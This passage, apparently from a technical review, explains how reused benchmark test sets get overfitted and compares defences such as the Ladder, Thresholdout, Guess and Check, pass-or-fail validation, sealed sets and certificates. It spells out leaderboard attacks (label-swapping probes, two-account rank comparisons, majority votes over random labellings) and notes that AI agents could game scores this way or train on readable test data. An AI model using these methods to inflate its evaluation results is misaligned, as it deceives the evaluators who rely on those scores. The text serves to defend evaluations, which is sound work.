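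The Ladder makes little difference to honest competitors. Blum and Hardt rescored 1,785 submissions by 200 teams to a Kaggle competition on photo quality, which had used 3,600 labels for its public scores. With the Ladder, only two of the top ten entries swapped places in the final ranking, and three changed places in the public one. The exact scores had not contained much more information than the Ladder's. On the private data, only two of the entries ranked second to tenth in public were significantly worse than the public leader after correction for multiple tests.

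The replay used a version that sets its own margin, equal to the standard error of the difference between the new submission and the best one so far. Zheng found an attack on this version that a fixed margin prevents. Correcting a single label raises a submission's score by 1/n, which exactly equals the margin, so the displayed score does not change. Correcting two labels raises the score by 2/n, which exceeds the margin, now √2/n, so the displayed score rises. A participant can therefore start with equal numbers of both labels, swap one pair at a time, and keep every swap that raises the displayed score.

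With this protection, participants learn less from their failures. The display does not distinguish a submission that fell just short from one that was useless, and it does not show a small real gain until further gains bring the total past the margin. This may matter little in practice, since the agents studied by Bertran, Roth and Wu did as well when they learned only whether they had set a new record.

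### Checking results against a hidden set

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, designed a different protection for developers who already have some data of their own. Their reusable holdout, also called Thresholdout, has one data set that the developer can see and a second, hidden one. For each query, it does the following:

1. Compute the average on both sets and compare them, with noise added to the threshold.
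2. If the averages are close, return the one from the visible set.
3. If they are far apart, return the average from the hidden set with noise added, and reduce a budget B by one.
4. Stop answering when the budget is used up.

An answer from the visible set reveals only that the hidden set agrees with it on that query. The number of queries, k, can therefore be exponential in the size of the hidden set, but the number of disagreements, B, can be at most about the square of that size. For error tolerance α, the hidden set must have order √B·log k/α² samples, apart from smaller logarithmic factors.

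Only the order of magnitude of √B/α² is useful. With a budget B of 100 disagreements and an error α of one percentage point, it equals 100,000, but the theorem's constants raise the requirement to about 20 billion records for 10,000 queries, far more than fresh samples would need. But in simulations by Rogers and colleagues with an allowed error of ten percentage points, Thresholdout answered all 40,000 queries accurately whenever it had more than 5,000 records. Adding noise alone did not achieve this accuracy even on the largest data set they tried.

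The visible set should not be the training data of a modern neural network. Such a network may be right on nearly all its training examples, so almost every query would use up some of the budget. A public validation set is a better choice, and Dwork and colleagues' theorem permits it because the visible set can be any second data set. A developer who overfits to the validation set still loses access to the hidden set early, perhaps in the middle of a project.

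Guess and Check, the main proposal of Rogers and colleagues, turns good behaviour in practice into a guarantee. Any method at all may guess an answer and an error margin for each query, using one part of the data. The system then checks the guess on a hidden part:

- If the guess is close enough to the hidden average for the stated margin to be safe, the system releases the guess unchanged.
- If it is not, the system releases a rounded version of the hidden average, and all later checks become stricter.

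The proof counts possible histories, as the proof for the Ladder does. After f failed checks in i queries, the number of histories is about C(i, f), the number of ways to choose which f of the i checks failed, multiplied once per failure by the number of possible rounded answers. A long run of successful checks requires almost no additional samples.

For the 10,000 model versions and margins of one point, a hidden set of about 460,000 records is enough to confirm every guess that lies within half a point of the hidden average, provided no check fails. If ten checks fail, about three million records are needed. The margins are valid however developers behave, but if developers overfit, either the margins widen or the system runs out of valid answers.

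In the experiments, only the queries at positions 4, 9, 16 and so on depended on earlier answers. Guess and Check answered about a hundred times as many queries as the best worst-case bound for noise allowed. With 2,000 or more records, it also did better than fresh samples. In a run with 30,000 records and 40,000 queries, four checks failed, and the guaranteed margin was almost always less than twice the actual error. *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* suggests adding its automatic estimate of the number of rounds to Guess and Check.

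### Submission limits and coarse feedback

Kaggle relied mainly on limiting how often participants could submit. This works well against accidental overfitting but poorly against an attack. Five submissions a day for 90 days make 450. On 10,000 examples with two possible labels, a majority vote over 450 random labellings would score about 57%, although its true accuracy is 50%. With ten accounts, it would score about 70%. Limits also restrict honest participants who have many ideas to test, and they favour teams with enough data to do most of their testing elsewhere.

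An evaluation that reports rounded scores still needs on the order of k/α² records in the worst case. Hiding the scores and showing only exact ranks can be worse. Zheng describes an attack in which a participant uses one account, A, to submit a guess at the labels and another, B, to submit the same guess with one label changed. The ranks show which guess is better. The participant then changes another label in the better guess and submits it from the account that is behind. If that account moves ahead, the change was right. Each label takes about one submission, so the participant learns all the labels in a test set of 10,000 after about 10,000 submissions. To prevent this, a leaderboard has to show participants with nearly equal scores as tied.

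An evaluator can reveal much less than a model's rank. Dwork and colleagues also propose SparseValidate, which answers only yes-or-no questions about the hidden set, such as whether a model reaches a required accuracy. If at most ten of 10,000 submissions pass, counting the possible feedback histories shows that about 440,000 records are enough to keep the error within one percentage point, only seven times as many as for a fixed list. A model whose accuracy is within one point of the pass mark may still get the wrong verdict, and developers whose models fail do not learn by how much.

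Pass-or-fail verdicts are especially useful when data are scarce and there are few evaluations, as with medical devices. The US regulator, the FDA, says good medical test data are hard to collect, so manufacturers want to reuse them when they update a device's AI model. It warns that repeated use can make results look too good, and it sees a need for methods for reusing the data.

Suppose a manufacturer tests 12 updates in a row and allows an error of five points. It needs about 14,800 patients if it uses a fresh sample for each update. If the manufacturer learns only whether each update passed, there are fewer than 2¹² possible queries, and 2,400 patients are enough for all 12 updates. If all 12 updates were fixed in advance, about 1,200 would be enough. The saving disappears if the manufacturer also sees the scores or learns which patients the model misdiagnosed.

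### Sealed sets and replacement

Most competitions protect their final result with a sealed test set, such as the private part of the data on Kaggle, which the organizer uses only once. The final entries are then a fixed list, however they were developed. About 41,500 sealed examples are enough to score 100 entries to within one percentage point, even if the scores on the public leaderboard are badly inflated.

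The organizer has to freeze the entries before opening the sealed set and allow no corrections afterwards. If participants can revise their models after seeing the result, the set becomes an ordinary test set. The sealed set also takes examples away from the public leaderboard, which makes the public scores less precise. Zheng adds that a misleading public leaderboard does harm even when the final ranking is sound, because it draws inexperienced participants into overfitting and ranks honest models below manipulated ones.

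A benchmark that runs for years keeps receiving submissions, so its operator has to replace the test set from time to time. Each new set starts a new batch, and ten sets of 64,500 examples each cover the 10,000 versions in the table. Participants can receive exact scores, but only after all submissions for a set are in. If they see scores earlier, replacing the set limits how long any overfitting lasts but does not guarantee accurate scores before the replacement.

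Apart from the labelling work, the main drawback of replacing a test set is that scores from different sets are not directly comparable. Even a careful replacement can be harder than the original, as the rebuilt ImageNet test set probably was. An operator should therefore score a selection of old models on every new set.

### Certificates for a whole analysis

Someone who receives a finished model can measure its accuracy to within one percentage point on a new sample of 18,400 records, regardless of how the developer built the model. Other claims, such as that an algorithm found the best model of a certain kind, are harder to check because they depend on whether every step of the analysis used accurate numbers. The obvious way to check such a claim is to repeat the whole analysis, which takes on the order of √k records.

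*Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* gives a method that needs far fewer samples. The developer publishes the result with a certificate consisting of the answers to all k queries. If the algorithm is deterministic, these answers determine every query it asked, so a user can run it on the published answers to recover the queries, then check all the answers on a new sample. Because the certificate fixes the queries before the user draws the sample, a sample of order log k/α² is enough.

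For 10,000 queries answered to the nearest percentage point, the certificate is about 8 kilobytes. Any number of users can check it, each on their own population. A hospital could check whether an analysis that a company ran on other patients also holds for its own. The check fails if the two populations differ in a way that affects the answers. If it succeeds, the result is valid for the hospital's patients even if the company cheated.

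If the algorithm makes random choices, a dishonest developer could try many random numbers and publish the run with the most convenient outcome. The paper addresses this by deriving the random numbers from the certificate itself with a hash function, which its proof treats as perfectly random. This works for algorithms that draw random numbers in a small, fixed number of stages, and only against developers with limited computing power.

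Certificates reduce the data needed but not the computation, because the user has to rerun the algorithm. They also require the analysis to be an algorithm. A developer who chose each change by intuition can publish the queries and answers, but a user cannot verify that the developer would have made the same choices if the answers had been different. If a user checks one certificate after another on the same sample, and developers revise their work in response to the verdicts, the evaluation is adaptive again.

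### Automated agents

AI agents have made it easy to run large numbers of evaluations. In the forest-type experiment by Sun and colleagues, a single run tested up to 1,600 candidate programs. On a test set of n = 10,000 examples, an agent making 5,000 evaluations a day would take 55 years to reach n² evaluations, so the quadratic limit is not the immediate problem. But if the scores are exact, the relevant limit is linear in n. An agent that deliberately combined random labellings by majority vote could reach 79% on two-label data within two days.

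Over a year, the agent would make about 1.8 million evaluations. For an error of one point, the different kinds of feedback would require the following numbers of test examples:

| Feedback to the agent | Records for one year |
|---|---|
| Every score at once, with noise | About 1 billion |
| Best score so far, at a precision of one point | 44 million |
| All scores once a day, with a fresh sample each day | 33 million |
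| Best score so far, if it rises only 20 times | 6 million |

An organizer has to treat agents that share their results as one participant with many accounts. Otherwise, an operator can get around a per-account limit by starting another copy of an agent. All these numbers also hold only if the agents cannot read the test examples. If they can, they may train on the examples directly, and no rule about scores prevents that.

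Most of an agent's evaluations guide its search and do not need a guarantee, so the agent can run them on separate validation data. If the agent submits one candidate a week to a protected test set and learns only whether it passed, about 200,000 examples are enough for a year.
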